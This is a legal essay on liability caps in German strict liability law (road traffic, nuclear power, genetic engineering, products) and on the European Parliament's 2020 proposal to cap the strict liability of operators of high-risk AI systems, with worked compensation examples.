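# Liability caps in German strict liability and in proposals for AI operator liability

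## How strict liability and its caps work in German law

A liability cap is the most that a liable party must pay under a given statute. In Germany, caps belong mainly to strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung), which makes people liable for damage caused by a dangerous thing or activity, even if no one was careless. Strict liability statutes cover motor vehicles, railways, aircraft and medicines. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed the same combination of strict liability and caps for operators of high-risk AI systems, with caps of EUR 2 million and EUR 1 million. How useful German law is as a guide depends on what its caps limit. Each cap applies to only one legal claim, and the victim often has another, so a cap may not limit the total the victim can recover.

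### Two tracks

Fault-based liability comes from the Civil Code (BGB) of 1900. Under section 823, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must compensate for the damage. The victim has to prove fault, which can be hard, but if they succeed, they recover the whole loss, with no maximum. German lawyers call this principle Totalreparation (full reparation).

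Strict liability is the exception in German law. The Civil Code has no general rule imposing liability without fault for dangerous activities; the legislature writes a separate provision for each hazard. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its risks. The federal government relied on this argument again in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a bill on e-scooter accidents. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the hazard caused the loss. In return, most of the statutes limit how much the liable party owes.

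### One accident on both tracks

Suppose the brakes of a delivery van fail without warning and the van hits a cyclist. A leasing company owns the van, a baker uses it for business, and one of the baker's employees is driving.

The cyclist's main claim is against the keeper (Halter), the person who uses a vehicle on their own account and controls it. Here the keeper is the baker, since ownership does not matter. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) makes the keeper liable for injury and property damage arising from the operation of the vehicle, and the only general defence is force majeure. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) explains that technical defects do not normally qualify, nor do errors of an automated driving system, because they are part of the vehicle's own operating risk. The baker therefore owes compensation even though nobody did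 anything wrong.

The driver is liable only if she was at fault. Section 18 presumes that she was, but she escapes liability if she proves that she took the care that traffic requires. After a sudden brake failure, she can probably prove this. The cyclist can also claim directly from the van's liability insurer under section 115 of the Insurance Contract Act (VVG).

Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act, in the English translation that juris publishes, currently caps liability for death and injury at EUR 5 million per event. If the cyclist's lifelong care and lost earnings come to EUR 6 million, he receives EUR 5 million and bears the remaining million himself.

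If the driver had instead been reading messages on her phone, and the cyclist could prove it, the driver would owe the full 6 million under section 823, because only claims under the general law of fault are exempt from the cap. The presumption in section 18 would not be enough, since liability under that section follows the Act's own rules on damages, including the cap.

### The uncapped claim beside the capped one

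The federal government's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung schadensersatzrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2001), the Bundestag bill behind the damages reform of 2002, explains that victims can recover their full loss up to the cap on the easier terms of strict liability. They can recover anything above the cap only through fault-based liability, which is unlimited. Victims whose losses exceed the cap therefore go without full compensation if nobody was at fault or if they cannot prove fault.

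E-scooter accidents give some idea of how often victims fail to prove fault. The Road Traffic Act has long exempted vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour from sections 7 and 18, so e-scooter victims have had to rely on section 823 alone. Insurers settled 1,150 claims by injured third parties in 2020 and 5,000 in 2023, according to the 2026 Bundestag bill, but many other victims run into difficulties before they reach a settlement. The insurance plate identifies the keeper but not the rider, and these are usually different people with rental scooters, which cause about 40 per cent of the damage to third parties. Even victims who find the rider regularly fail to prove that this rider parked the scooter badly, as happened in courts in Munich, Berlin and Cologne, because a passer-by or a storm may have knocked it over. Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem, because the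 insurer owes nothing until the victim has proved the rider's fault. For this reason, the government proposed in May 2026 to bring e-scooters under sections 7 and 18.

These victims have no strict liability claim, so their cases do not directly concern caps. But a badly injured person whose loss exceeds a cap has no strict liability claim for the excess, just as the scooter victim has none for any of the loss.

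### From the railways to the motor car

Strict liability in German law came before the caps that now limit it. Prussia made railway companies liable without fault in section 25 of its Railway Act of 1838, and the Imperial Liability Act of 1871 extended the idea to all of Germany. Neither statute originally capped the amount of liability, though the 1871 Act allowed a railway to defend itself by citing force majeure or the victim's own fault.

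The motor car raised the question again. Work on the Civil Code had begun before cars were important. As von Gadow (2002) recounts in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung*, cars were as fast as trains but could appear on any road and from any direction. They also made defendants of ordinary private people, which the railway never had. A first motor liability bill went to a Reichstag committee of fourteen members (parliamentary index of the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, under *Kraftfahrzeuge*) but never became law.

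The next Reichstag kept pressing for liability. According to the later index entry of the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, also headed *Kraftfahrzeuge*, members adopted a motion for liability covering both personal injury and property damage, with force majeure and the victim's own fault as the only defences. The motion mentioned no ceiling. The government's second bill led to the Motor Vehicle Act of 3 May 1909, which did set ceilings. The house passed the Act unanimously, and Magnus (2020) identifies it as the first version of today's Road Traffic Act.

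An old motoring magazine in the Zwischengas archive illustrated the effect with an example. A chauffeur is to blame for an accident, but the car's keeper, who employs him, can show that he was not at fault himself. The chauffeur must pay all three sums the victim has sued for. The keeper owes 10,000 marks in damages and an annuity of 3,000 marks a year, but nothing for pain and suffering. The magazine explained that claimants routinely pleaded both statutes at once to get whatever each allowed.

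German law capped liability for cars in 1909, although it set no cap for railways at the time. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek index of the debate lists limits on liability alongside the position of people with small cars, special treatment for slow lorries, and the damage a liability law might do to the car industry. Because the index records topics and not arguments, it is weak evidence that any one of these concerns led to the cap. The official reasons are explicit only in a much later document, the 2001 Bundestag bill, in which the government said that the cap is the counterpart to liability without fault and that it keeps the risk insurable on reasonable terms.

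The insurance argument for caps has an awkward history, because the Reichstag did not require keepers to insure in 1909. It voted down a motion on the subject and instead asked the government for a future law that would group all keepers into a compulsory association and make that association liable to victims. One deputy, von Maltzan, had earlier called for such an association to protect the public from motorists without means. His concern was sound, because a cap may make a risk easier to insure but does nothing for the victim of a keeper who has neither insurance nor money.

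Caps later applied to railways too. By 1977 the Imperial Liability Act included them, and a government bill before the Bundestag proposed doubling them along with the caps for road traffic.

### The settings of a cap

Two statutes can both have a cap and treat the same victim very differently, because the headline figure is only one of several choices. The 2001 Bundestag bill shows most of them in a single statute. These were its proposed ceilings for road traffic, which later amendments have replaced:

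| Damage | Ceiling in the 2001 bill |
| --- | --- |
| One person killed or injured | EUR 600,000, or EUR 36,000 a year |
| Several people, same event | EUR 3 million in total, or EUR 180,000 a year |
| Property, same event | EUR 300,000 |
| Dangerous goods: several people, same event | EUR 6 million in total, or EUR 360,000 a year |
| Dangerous goods: land and buildings, same event | EUR 6 million |

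A per-person cap limits what each victim can receive, while a per-event cap limits the total for everyone hurt in the same accident. If the victims' claims add up to S and exceed the per-event cap C, the law reduces them all in the same proportion, so a victim with a claim of K receives K × C/S.

Suppose five people in an accident each lose EUR 600,000 and a sixth, the most seriously injured, loses EUR 900,000. Under the bill, the per-person cap first reduces the sixth claim to EUR 600,000. The claims then total EUR 3.6 million, which exceeds the per-event cap of EUR 3 million, so each victim receives EUR 500,000. That leaves five of them EUR 100,000 short and the sixth EUR 400,000 short. With only the per-event cap, the sixth would have received about EUR 692,000 and the others about EUR 462,000 each. A per-person cap thus reduces compensation for the most seriously injured and, in a large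 accident, redistributes some of it to the other victims. The current section 12 has only a per-event limit for injuries.

Separate caps for injury and property damage prevent property claims from using up the money for injured people. The choice between a lump sum and an annuity also affects the total a person can receive. In the bill, the maximum yearly annuity is always 6 per cent of the maximum lump sum, so total annuity payments exceed the lump sum after less than seventeen years. A person who draws the maximum annuity for fifty years receives EUR 1.8 million, three times the lump-sum cap.

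The German government said the caps were generally based on an average large loss. They are meant to cover ordinary serious accidents but not extreme ones. Most of the caps had not changed since 1977, although by 1999 consumer prices had risen by 78 per cent and the weekly wages of industrial workers had more than doubled. Hospital spending per inpatient rose from DM 3,263 in 1977 to DM 8,084 in 1997. The government conceded that the caps no longer protected victims who had only a strict liability claim. It also wanted the per-person limits to match across statutes, arguing that a paraplegic's annuity should not depend on which kind of hazard caused the injury.

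Finally, a cap can fix the amount of compulsory cover (Deckungsvorsorge), the insurance or other security that a liable party must hold. In aviation law, the bill set six caps for damage to people and property outside the aircraft, from EUR 1.5 million to EUR 60 million. For most aircraft, the licensing regulations used the same provision to set the keeper's minimum insurance, so that money would be available to pay claims up to the cap.

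### What changed in 2002

Until 2002, German law granted compensation for pain and suffering (Schmerzensgeld) almost exclusively under fault-based liability, so the capped strict liability claim generally did not include it. A pedestrian who lost a leg could recover medical costs and lost earnings from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault, but no compensation for the injury itself.

Anyone seriously hurt therefore had a reason to argue about fault, even when the loss was far below the cap. Courts had to examine fault as well as strict liability in every strict liability case involving bodily injury. In the 2001 Bundestag bill, the government complained that this defeated the purpose of strict liability, which was to allocate risks by a simple objective test. It also observed that judges had kept creating new duties of care so that they could find a breach.

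The reform moved compensation for pain and suffering into the general law of damages and made it available under both fault-based and strict liability. It also widened the keeper's liability by allowing only force majeure as a defence. Previously, a keeper could also avoid liability by showing that the accident was an unavoidable event, such as when a child ran into the road and the driver was not at fault. Section 7 now also protects passengers who ride for free.

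For most victims, the strict claim now covers every kind of loss that a fault claim would, so they no longer need to prove fault. Victims whose loss exceeds the cap still need to prove it to recover the rest. Previously, victims had to prove fault to recover anything for pain and suffering. Compensation for pain and suffering now also counts towards the cap, which the government gave as one of its reasons for raising the caps in the same bill.

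### Strict liability without a ceiling

Strict liability does not inherently require a cap, and German law has several strict liabilities without one. The 2001 Bundestag bill added an exception to the Road Traffic Act's caps for damage from armoured tracked vehicles. In practice these are the armed forces' tanks, and the state does not need a cap to get insurance on reasonable terms.

Private citizens face unlimited strict liability too. Under section 833 of the Civil Code, the keeper of a pet is liable for all the damage the animal causes, however careful the keeper was. Only people who keep domestic animals for their work or livelihood, such as farmers, can avoid liability by proving that they took proper care. On paper, the owner of a dog that knocks down a cyclist faces harsher liability than the keeper of a lorry that does the same, because the lorry keeper's strict liability is capped.

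Under the Water Resources Act, industry faces strict liability for water pollution without a cap. Section 89 requires anyone who discharges substances into a body of water and harms its quality to compensate others for the resulting loss, regardless of fault. The same applies to the operator of a plant from which such substances escape. The legislature set no limit on the operator's liability even though a chemical spill can ruin fisheries and waterworks far downstream, a large and unpredictable loss of the kind that a cap is supposed to keep insurable.

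## The caps for road traffic, nuclear power, genetic engineering and products

The caps in German strict liability statutes differ in size, in which losses count towards them, and in whether anyone has to hold the money to pay. One of the best-known caps, on the liability of nuclear operators, ended in 1985. Another, on the liability of producers, no longer applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

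### Road traffic

Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act, as amended in May 2026, limits liability to EUR 5 million for deaths and injuries and EUR 1 million for property damage (consolidated text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz). Both caps apply per event, and if the total claims exceed a cap, each claim is reduced proportionally. The cap for deaths and injuries covers treatment, care, lost earnings, pain and suffering, funeral costs, maintenance for dependants and compensation for the grief of close relatives.

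Under the 2001 bill, a road accident victim could exceed the injury cap by drawing yearly payments for long enough. The cap now also applies to the capital value of an annuity, which prevents this.

Both caps double for vehicles that drive themselves, to EUR 10 million and EUR 2 million. The Bundestag introduced the higher caps in 2017 for automated driving, in which the system steers but a driver must be ready to take over. In 2021 it extended them to autonomous driving, in which a vehicle needs no driver within an approved area and a technical supervisor can switch it off remotely. The cyclist in the earlier example would have recovered the full EUR 6 million loss if the baker's van had been driving itself.

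Little justification for the doubling is on record. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe it as compensation for increased risk. The federal government's bill on autonomous driving, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), justified the extension as protection for victims. The government saw no need to raise the caps again, because autonomous vehicles do not cause greater damage than automated ones.

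In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, the federation of German consumer organisations, objected that the government expected automation to make roads safer, yet doubled the cap on the keeper's liability as if automation made them more dangerous. Aircraft have flown on autopilot for decades, and aviation law sets no higher cap for it. The federation also expected keepers to pay higher insurance premiums because of software faults they could not influence. It wanted the manufacturer to be strictly liable under the Road Traffic Act and to be the first party that victims could sue.

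The safety argument is only partly convincing. A cap limits liability for a single accident, so fewer accidents are no reason to keep the cap low. But the federation also asked why automated vehicles should cause more serious accidents than human drivers, and the 2021 bill did not answer that question because it compared autonomous vehicles only with automated ones.

A better argument for a higher cap is that victims depend more on the capped claim against the keeper when software drives. A victim of bad human driving can bring an uncapped claim against the driver, but when software drives, often nobody in the vehicle is at fault. The technical supervisor can be liable for negligence without a cap, and the keeper must insure the supervisor too. But as the Bundesregierung explained, the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, so many accidents will happen without the supervisor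 being at fault.

The same concern led to another change in 2021. The exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour would have left a slow driverless shuttle with neither a liable driver nor a liable keeper, so the Bundestag removed the exemption for vehicles in autonomous operation.

The higher caps have had little practical use so far. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for automated systems in production cars but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand.

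Commercial passenger transport has its own formula. If more than eight passengers are killed or injured, the cap for the keeper of the vehicle carrying them rises by EUR 600,000 for each further passenger. For a coach crash that injures 30 passengers, the calculation is:

5 million + (30 − 8) × 0.6 million = EUR 18.2 million

If the passengers' losses total EUR 26 million, each receives 70 per cent of their loss, so someone who lost EUR 2 million gets EUR 1.4 million. The increase applies only to the coach's keeper. If a lorry with failed brakes caused the crash, the lorry keeper's strict liability to the same 30 people is still capped at EUR 5 million.

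Section 12a raises the limits for dangerous goods to EUR 10 million for injuries and another EUR 10 million for damage to land and buildings, if the dangerous properties of the cargo caused the harm. Section 12b exempts armoured tracked vehicles from these limits.

The Compulsory Insurance Act (PflVG) requires cover of at least EUR 7.5 million for injuries and EUR 1.3 million for property damage. These minimums exceed the ordinary caps, which makes sense because the insurer must also pay uncapped fault claims. But they are lower than the doubled caps for self-driving cars, so a keeper can owe more under strict liability than the law requires insurance to cover. This gap matters less in practice because German motor policies commonly provide EUR 100 million of cover.

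### Nuclear power

German nuclear operators have had unlimited liability in principle since 1985, and section 31 of the Atomic Energy Act (AtG) now sets out this rule. The 1959 Act originally capped their liability at DM 500 million, and the legislature later raised the cap to DM 1 billion.

A nuclear operator's liability comes from the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty that German law applies directly. The operator is liable without fault, and victims cannot sue anyone else, such as the company that built the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, also leaves victims with no separate fault claim. A cap on the operator's liability would therefore limit a victim's total compensation, which the cap on a car keeper's liability does not necessarily do.

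One of the two remaining limits applies to accidents caused directly by exceptional events such as war or insurrection. Under the Convention, the operator would owe nothing in these cases, but German law makes the operator liable for up to EUR 2.5 billion. The cap therefore limits only this additional liability and does not reduce what victims could claim under the Convention.

The other limit applies to damage abroad and depends on reciprocity. Victims in another country have an unlimited claim only if that country would offer German victims equivalent protection. Otherwise they can claim no more than their own country would provide in the reverse case. France, for instance, limits its operators' liability to EUR 700 million, so after a German accident near the Rhine, French victims would not have the unlimited claims that German victims would have.

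Even when liability is unlimited, victims can recover only what the operator can pay. Section 13 therefore requires operators to have financial cover, which the licensing authority sets at up to EUR 2.5 billion. For the large power reactors, insurance provided about EUR 256 million of this, and the energy companies that owned the plants covered the rest through mutual guarantees.

Under section 34, the state steps in if the required cover does not pay. Its indemnity also has a maximum of EUR 2.5 billion, but this is not a second 2.5 billion on top of the first. Whatever the operator's cover pays reduces the state's share. Suppose an accident causes EUR 6 billion of damage in Germany:

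- If the cover pays its full EUR 2.5 billion, the state owes nothing under the indemnity. The operator must find the remaining EUR 3.5 billion from its own assets.
- If the cover yields only EUR 1 billion, the state contributes EUR 1.5 billion. The operator still owes the remaining EUR 3.5 billion.

If the operator becomes insolvent, the victims compete for what is left, and under section 35 the legislature decides how to divide it. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but the liability rules still apply to plants being dismantled and to stores of spent fuel.

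### Genetic engineering

Section 32 of the Genetic Engineering Act (GenTG) makes operators strictly liable if an organism causes injury or property damage because of properties that result from genetic engineering. An operator is anyone who runs a genetic engineering facility, carries out genetic engineering work, releases the organisms or first puts them on the market. Operators are liable even in cases of force majeure.

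Section 33 caps this liability at EUR 85 million. Unlike the Road Traffic Act, it sets a single cap for injuries and property damage. If an escaped organism causes EUR 60 million of harm to people's health and EUR 110 million of damage to crops and livestock, the claims add up to twice the cap, and each claimant receives half of their claim. If property claims had a separate limit, the people whose health was harmed would receive full compensation.

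Once victims have shown that a genetically modified organism caused the damage, section 34 creates a presumption that its engineered properties were responsible. The operator can rebut this by showing that other properties of the organism probably caused the damage. Victims must still prove that the organism harmed them, which may be the hardest part if it has spread unnoticed. To help with this, section 35 gives them a right to information from the operator and the authorities.

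Section 36 of the Act requires the federal government to issue an ordinance making financial security compulsory for operators of higher-risk laboratories and for anyone who releases modified organisms. No government is known to have issued one since the Act was passed in 1990. A small biotechnology company can therefore be liable for EUR 85 million without having the money or insurance to pay it. Von Maltzan saw the same problem with motorists before 1909.

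Victims can still claim damages above the cap under fault-based liability, which section 37 leaves intact. Section 37 also places products with a marketing authorisation under product liability instead of this regime, so the end of the product liability cap will affect genetic engineering too. The EUR 85 million limit will still apply to liability for harm caused by an organism that escapes from a laboratory, but not for harm caused by a defective authorised seed that comes onto the market after the change.

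### Products

Under the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG) of 1989, a producer's liability for deaths and injuries is capped at EUR 85 million. Property damage has no cap, but the victim bears the first EUR 500. The cap applies to the total for all deaths and injuries caused by the same defect, even if they occur in separate accidents. If a faulty heater injures 500 people in separate homes and their losses total EUR 100 million, each can recover 85 per cent of their loss. The cap is hard to apply because injuries from one defect may appear over several years, and nobody knows the final total when the first victims claim.

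The 1989 Act implemented a European directive that allowed member states to set a cap. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces that directive, contains no such option, and member states cannot deviate from it. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill for a new Product Liability Act, therefore sets no maximum amount. The government sent the bill to the Bundestag in February 2026. A directive does not by itself impose liability on private companies, so removing the cap also depends on the bill becoming law.

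The new law applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The old law, including the cap, continues to apply to products placed on the market before then, even if they injure someone years later. For software the dividing line may be hard to draw, because a program launched in November 2026 could be very different after a year of updates.

Software is the most important addition. Lawyers had long disputed whether it was a product under the old law. The new definition includes it however the manufacturer supplies it, and the Bundesregierung stated that this makes manufacturers of AI systems liable too. Businesses can also be liable for software they supply free of charge in the course of business.

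The bill adapts the idea of a defect to products that change after sale. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer who can still provide updates remains in control of the product and can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

Liability without a cap is still not liability for everything. The victim must show that the product was defective, although new rules on evidence make this easier. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

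- **Injury:** The bill covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health.
- **Property:** It covers damage to other belongings, but not to the defective product itself or to things used exclusively for work.
- **Data:** It covers the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

If an AI program deletes someone's family photographs, the manufacturer may have to pay to recover them. If it deletes a company's customer records, gives bad investment advice or unfairly rejects a job applicant, the Act does not cover the resulting financial loss. The Act also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product.

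Manufacturers also keep the development-risk defence, under which they are not liable if the state of science and technology made it impossible to discover the defect. This could matter a good deal for AI systems whose failures are hard to predict, but the manufacturer must prove this for the whole period in which it controlled the product.

After an accident with a self-driving car, the victim may have a claim of up to EUR 10 million against the keeper and an unlimited claim against the manufacturer. The consumer federation feared in 2017 that victims could claim only from the keeper, but section 16 of the Road Traffic Act preserves claims against others. Proving the manufacturer's liability is the greater obstacle. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, insurers that have paid a victim often fail to recover the money from the manufacturer because they cannot prove a specific breach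 of duty. An injured person is unlikely to find this easier, at least without the new rules on evidence.

The new Act generally does not apply to businesses that only use an AI system. For example, a hospital that buys diagnostic software does not become its manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the software.

### The caps compared

The table also includes the Environmental Liability Act (UmweltHG), which covers emissions from listed industrial plants, the Liability Act (HaftPflG) for railways, and the Medicinal Products Act (AMG). Railways and medicines still have per-person caps, which road traffic law no longer has. Under strict liability, a person paralysed by a derailed train can recover at most EUR 600,000, or EUR 36,000 a year, while a person with the same injury from a car can recover up to EUR 5 million. In 2001 the government wanted to end such differences.

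| Area and liable party | Cap | What the cap covers | If claims exceed it | Compulsory cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic: keeper | EUR 5 million for injury; EUR 1 million for property | One event | Pro-rata reduction | EUR 7.5 million for injury; EUR 1.3 million for property |
| Automated and autonomous driving: keeper | EUR 10 million for injury; EUR 2 million for property | One event | Pro-rata reduction | Same general minimums |
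| Nuclear power: operator | None in principle; EUR 2.5 billion for exceptional causes; reciprocal limits abroad | One nuclear incident | Legislature decides how to distribute insufficient funds | Up to EUR 2.5 billion, backed by a state indemnity |
| Genetic engineering: operator | EUR 85 million | Injury and property together, one event | Pro-rata reduction | Planned, but no ordinance known |
| Products marketed up to 8 December 2026: producer | EUR 85 million for injury; none for property | All injuries from the same defect | Pro-rata reduction | None |
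| Products marketed from 9 December 2026: manufacturer and certain others in the supply chain | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| Environmental damage: plant operator | EUR 85 million for injury; EUR 85 million for property | One environmental impact | Pro-rata reduction | Planned for especially hazardous plants, but no ordinance known |
| Railways: operator | EUR 600,000 or EUR 36,000 a year for injury; EUR 300,000 for property, excluding land | Each injured person; property per event | Pro-rata reduction for property | Liability insurance |
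| Medicines: pharmaceutical company | EUR 600,000 or EUR 36,000 a year per person; EUR 120 million or EUR 7.2 million a year in total | Each injured person; all injuries from the same medicine | Pro-rata reduction of the total | Cover up to the caps |

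## The European Parliament's 2020 proposal to cap AI operator liability

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on liability for operating AI systems. The Parliament cannot formally propose EU legislation, but it can request a proposal and attach the text it wants. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles. The regulation would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with caps of EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million for other losses. The Commission took a different approach, and the text never became law.

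### Earlier ideas about limiting liability

Three years earlier, in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance for the damage a robot caused. Contributors might pay once, when the robot went on the market, or regularly during its lifetime.

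Except in cases of property damage, the same resolution opposed limiting the extent of compensation merely because a robot had caused the harm. The two positions are compatible if the fund covers any compensation that the liable party does not pay.

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, concentrated on who should be liable. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that runs in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm, but proposed no maximum amount. It treated compensation funds as a last resort for victims who have a valid claim but cannot get anyone to pay it.

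### Strict liability for high-risk systems

Under the 2020 text, an AI system is high-risk if it operates autonomously and has a significant potential to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was to list all such systems, but the Parliament left it blank. The Commission would review the annex at least every six months.

Two kinds of operator can be liable. The frontend operator benefits from the system and has some control over its risk, like a company that runs a driverless shuttle. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, like a firm that maintains the shuttle's software remotely. If both are liable under the regulation, the victim can claim full compensation from either, and the two then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

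Article 4 makes operators of AI systems listed in the annex liable even if they took every precaution. They cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously, and only force majeure excuses them. Operators of other AI systems are liable only for fault, but they have to prove that they were not at fault.

The European Parliament justified this by comparing the operator to a car owner, who also controls a source of danger to the public. An earlier draft had compared the operator to the owner of "a car or pet". The comparison to a pet owner fits poorly with a law that caps liability, at least in Germany, where most pet keepers are strictly liable without limit.

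The frontend operator must have liability insurance that covers the capped amounts, and the backend operator must have equivalent business or product liability cover. Existing compulsory insurance is enough if it covers those amounts. Members acknowledged that insurers had little claims data and that sufficiently autonomous systems were still very rare.

### The caps in the first draft

Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the file, presented his draft to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in May 2020. The draft imposed strict liability only on the "deployer", a role roughly equivalent to the later "frontend operator". Its annex listed drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places.

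Voss proposed caps of EUR 10 million for death and injury and EUR 2 million for property damage. Each cap limited the total compensation for "one or several persons" harmed by the same operation of the same system. The amounts and the per-event structure match the caps for automated driving in the German Road Traffic Act, although the draft does not refer to that Act.

The final version changed several parts of the clause:

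| | Draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, October 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death and injury | EUR 10 million | EUR 2 million |
| Property | EUR 2 million | EUR 1 million, also covering significant immaterial harm |
| Whose harm the cap covers | "one or several persons" | "an affected person" |
| Several victims of the same operation | Pro-rata reduction to the maximum total | The same wording |

The proposal covers immaterial harm, such as damage to someone's reputation, only if it leads to a verifiable economic loss. Antunes, a law professor at the Catholic University of Portugal, criticised this condition in *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial* (2021). Antunes argued that violations of personality rights often cause serious psychological harm and that European legal systems traditionally compensate such harm without requiring a financial loss.

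### Per person or per event?

The adopted Article 5 leaves unclear whether the EUR 2 million cap for death or injury applies to each victim or to all victims together. Paragraph 1 caps what an operator owes for the death or injury of "an affected person", which suggests a cap for each victim. But paragraph 2 requires a pro-rata reduction when the combined compensation for several victims exceeds "the maximum total amounts provided for in paragraph 1", which suggests a single cap for all of them. Paragraph 1 of the draft did set a total, but the Parliament removed the word "total" from that paragraph and left it in paragraph 2.

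The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, support both readings. In recital 16, the Parliament explained that the ceiling was low because it concerned "the harm or damage of a single person resulting from a single operation". Voss had referred only to a single operation, so someone added the reference to a single person during the negotiations. That addition and the new wording of paragraph 1 are good evidence that at least some members wanted a per-person cap. This could also explain the fall from EUR 10 million to EUR 2 million, since a cap for one victim can be lower than a cap for all victims.

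Recital 22 suggests instead that the cap applies per event. It deals with exceptional cases in which compensation far exceeds the maximum amounts, and the Parliament added the example of "an event incurring collective damages" to the draft. Compensation for a large number of victims can exceed a per-event cap even when no individual loss is very high, which could not happen under a per-person cap.

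The per-event reading is legally stronger. Recitals can help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, and paragraph 2 would have no purpose under a per-person cap. If no victim can receive more than EUR 2 million, there is no total to exceed. Paragraph 2 could have a purpose under a per-person cap if it applied to a widow and children claiming for the same death, but its wording does not easily cover them. It refers to people who "suffer harm or damage", which the text defines as harm to life, health or property or significant immaterial harm, and the loss of a breadwinner does not fit easily within that definition. Antunes also read paragraph 2 as applying the limits to all victims together.

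The per-person reading may still be closer to what the negotiators intended. They do not seem to have checked the clause carefully. Article 6 places compensation for injuries "within the amount set out in Article 5(1)(b)", which is the cap for property. Taken literally, Article 6 would limit an injured survivor to EUR 1 million. The mistake was already in the draft.

### What the two readings mean for victims

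If a driverless vehicle injures ten people and each loses EUR 1 million, the claims total EUR 10 million. Under the per-event reading, this is five times the cap of EUR 2 million, so each person receives EUR 200,000. Under the per-person reading, each receives the full EUR 1 million. They would also be fully compensated under Voss's draft or the German cap for autonomous driving, both of which allow EUR 10 million in total.

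Other accidents change the order. The table shows what each victim would receive:

| Accident | Adopted text, per event | Adopted text, per person | Voss draft | German cap for autonomous driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people lose EUR 1 million each | EUR 200,000 | EUR 1 million | EUR 1 million | EUR 1 million |
| Twenty people lose EUR 1 million each | EUR 100,000 | EUR 1 million | EUR 500,000 | EUR 500,000 |
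| One person loses EUR 6 million | EUR 2 million | EUR 2 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 6 million |

The per-person reading gives victims the most compensation in a large accident with moderate injuries. But a single victim who needs lifelong care gets only EUR 2 million on either reading, a third of the loss in this example. That person would get less under the adopted text than under the draft.

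German victims might have lost existing protection. Under Article 4(5), the regulation would prevail over national law if the two conflicted on whether an AI system was subject to strict liability. If driverless vehicles had entered the annex, German courts would have had to decide whether the Road Traffic Act's higher caps still applied. Arguably, the two laws do not conflict when both impose strict liability, but the European Parliament wanted full harmonisation, which is hard to reconcile with one member state keeping a cap five times as high.

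### Could a victim claim the excess?

German road traffic law expressly preserves the uncapped claim for fault. The 2020 text has no equally clear provision.

Article 2(3) preserves additional claims against the operator under contracts and under rules on product liability, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental protection. Voss's draft had preserved only contractual claims. The Parliament's longer list still does not mention general tort law, the source of the ordinary negligence claim that an injured stranger would be most likely to need.

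A victim could argue that the omission does not matter, because Article 5 limits only what an operator owes "under this Regulation". The European Parliament also wrote that victims need a right to full compensation and should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm. An operator would answer that a detailed list of exceptions implies that other claims are excluded, especially in a law intended to harmonise liability fully. The text does not settle the dispute, so the victim would bear the risk of losing.

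If the operator's argument succeeded, the operator of a more dangerous system would, strangely, pay less for the same negligence. For example, an operator might ignore repeated warnings about a delivery robot's brakes, and the robot might then cause a cyclist a loss of EUR 6 million. If the robot is in the annex, the operator would owe at most EUR 2 million. If it is not, Article 9 leaves the amount of compensation to national law, so in Germany the operator would owe the full EUR 6 million.

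Product liability does not reliably fill the gap either. Article 2(3) preserves product liability claims against an operator, but Article 11 gives the regulation priority over the Product Liability Directive when the only operator is also the producer. A company that builds robotaxis and is their only operator could rely on Article 11 to limit its liability to EUR 2 million, while an injured pedestrian would cite Article 2(3). Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also found that the proposal does not conclusively clarify manufacturers' responsibility.

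### The reason for a low ceiling

The Parliament explained the size of the caps mainly in recital 16, by comparing them with caps on product liability. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 required any national cap to be at least EUR 70 million, because such a cap covers all injuries from the same defect. An operator's cap covers one operation of one system, so the Parliament concluded that it should be much lower.

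This is a reasonable argument for a lower total cap when one operation can harm only a few people, but not for a low cap per person. As the German government argued in 2001, a paraplegic's compensation should not depend on the kind of hazard. Under the German product liability cap, a single victim could recover several million euros.

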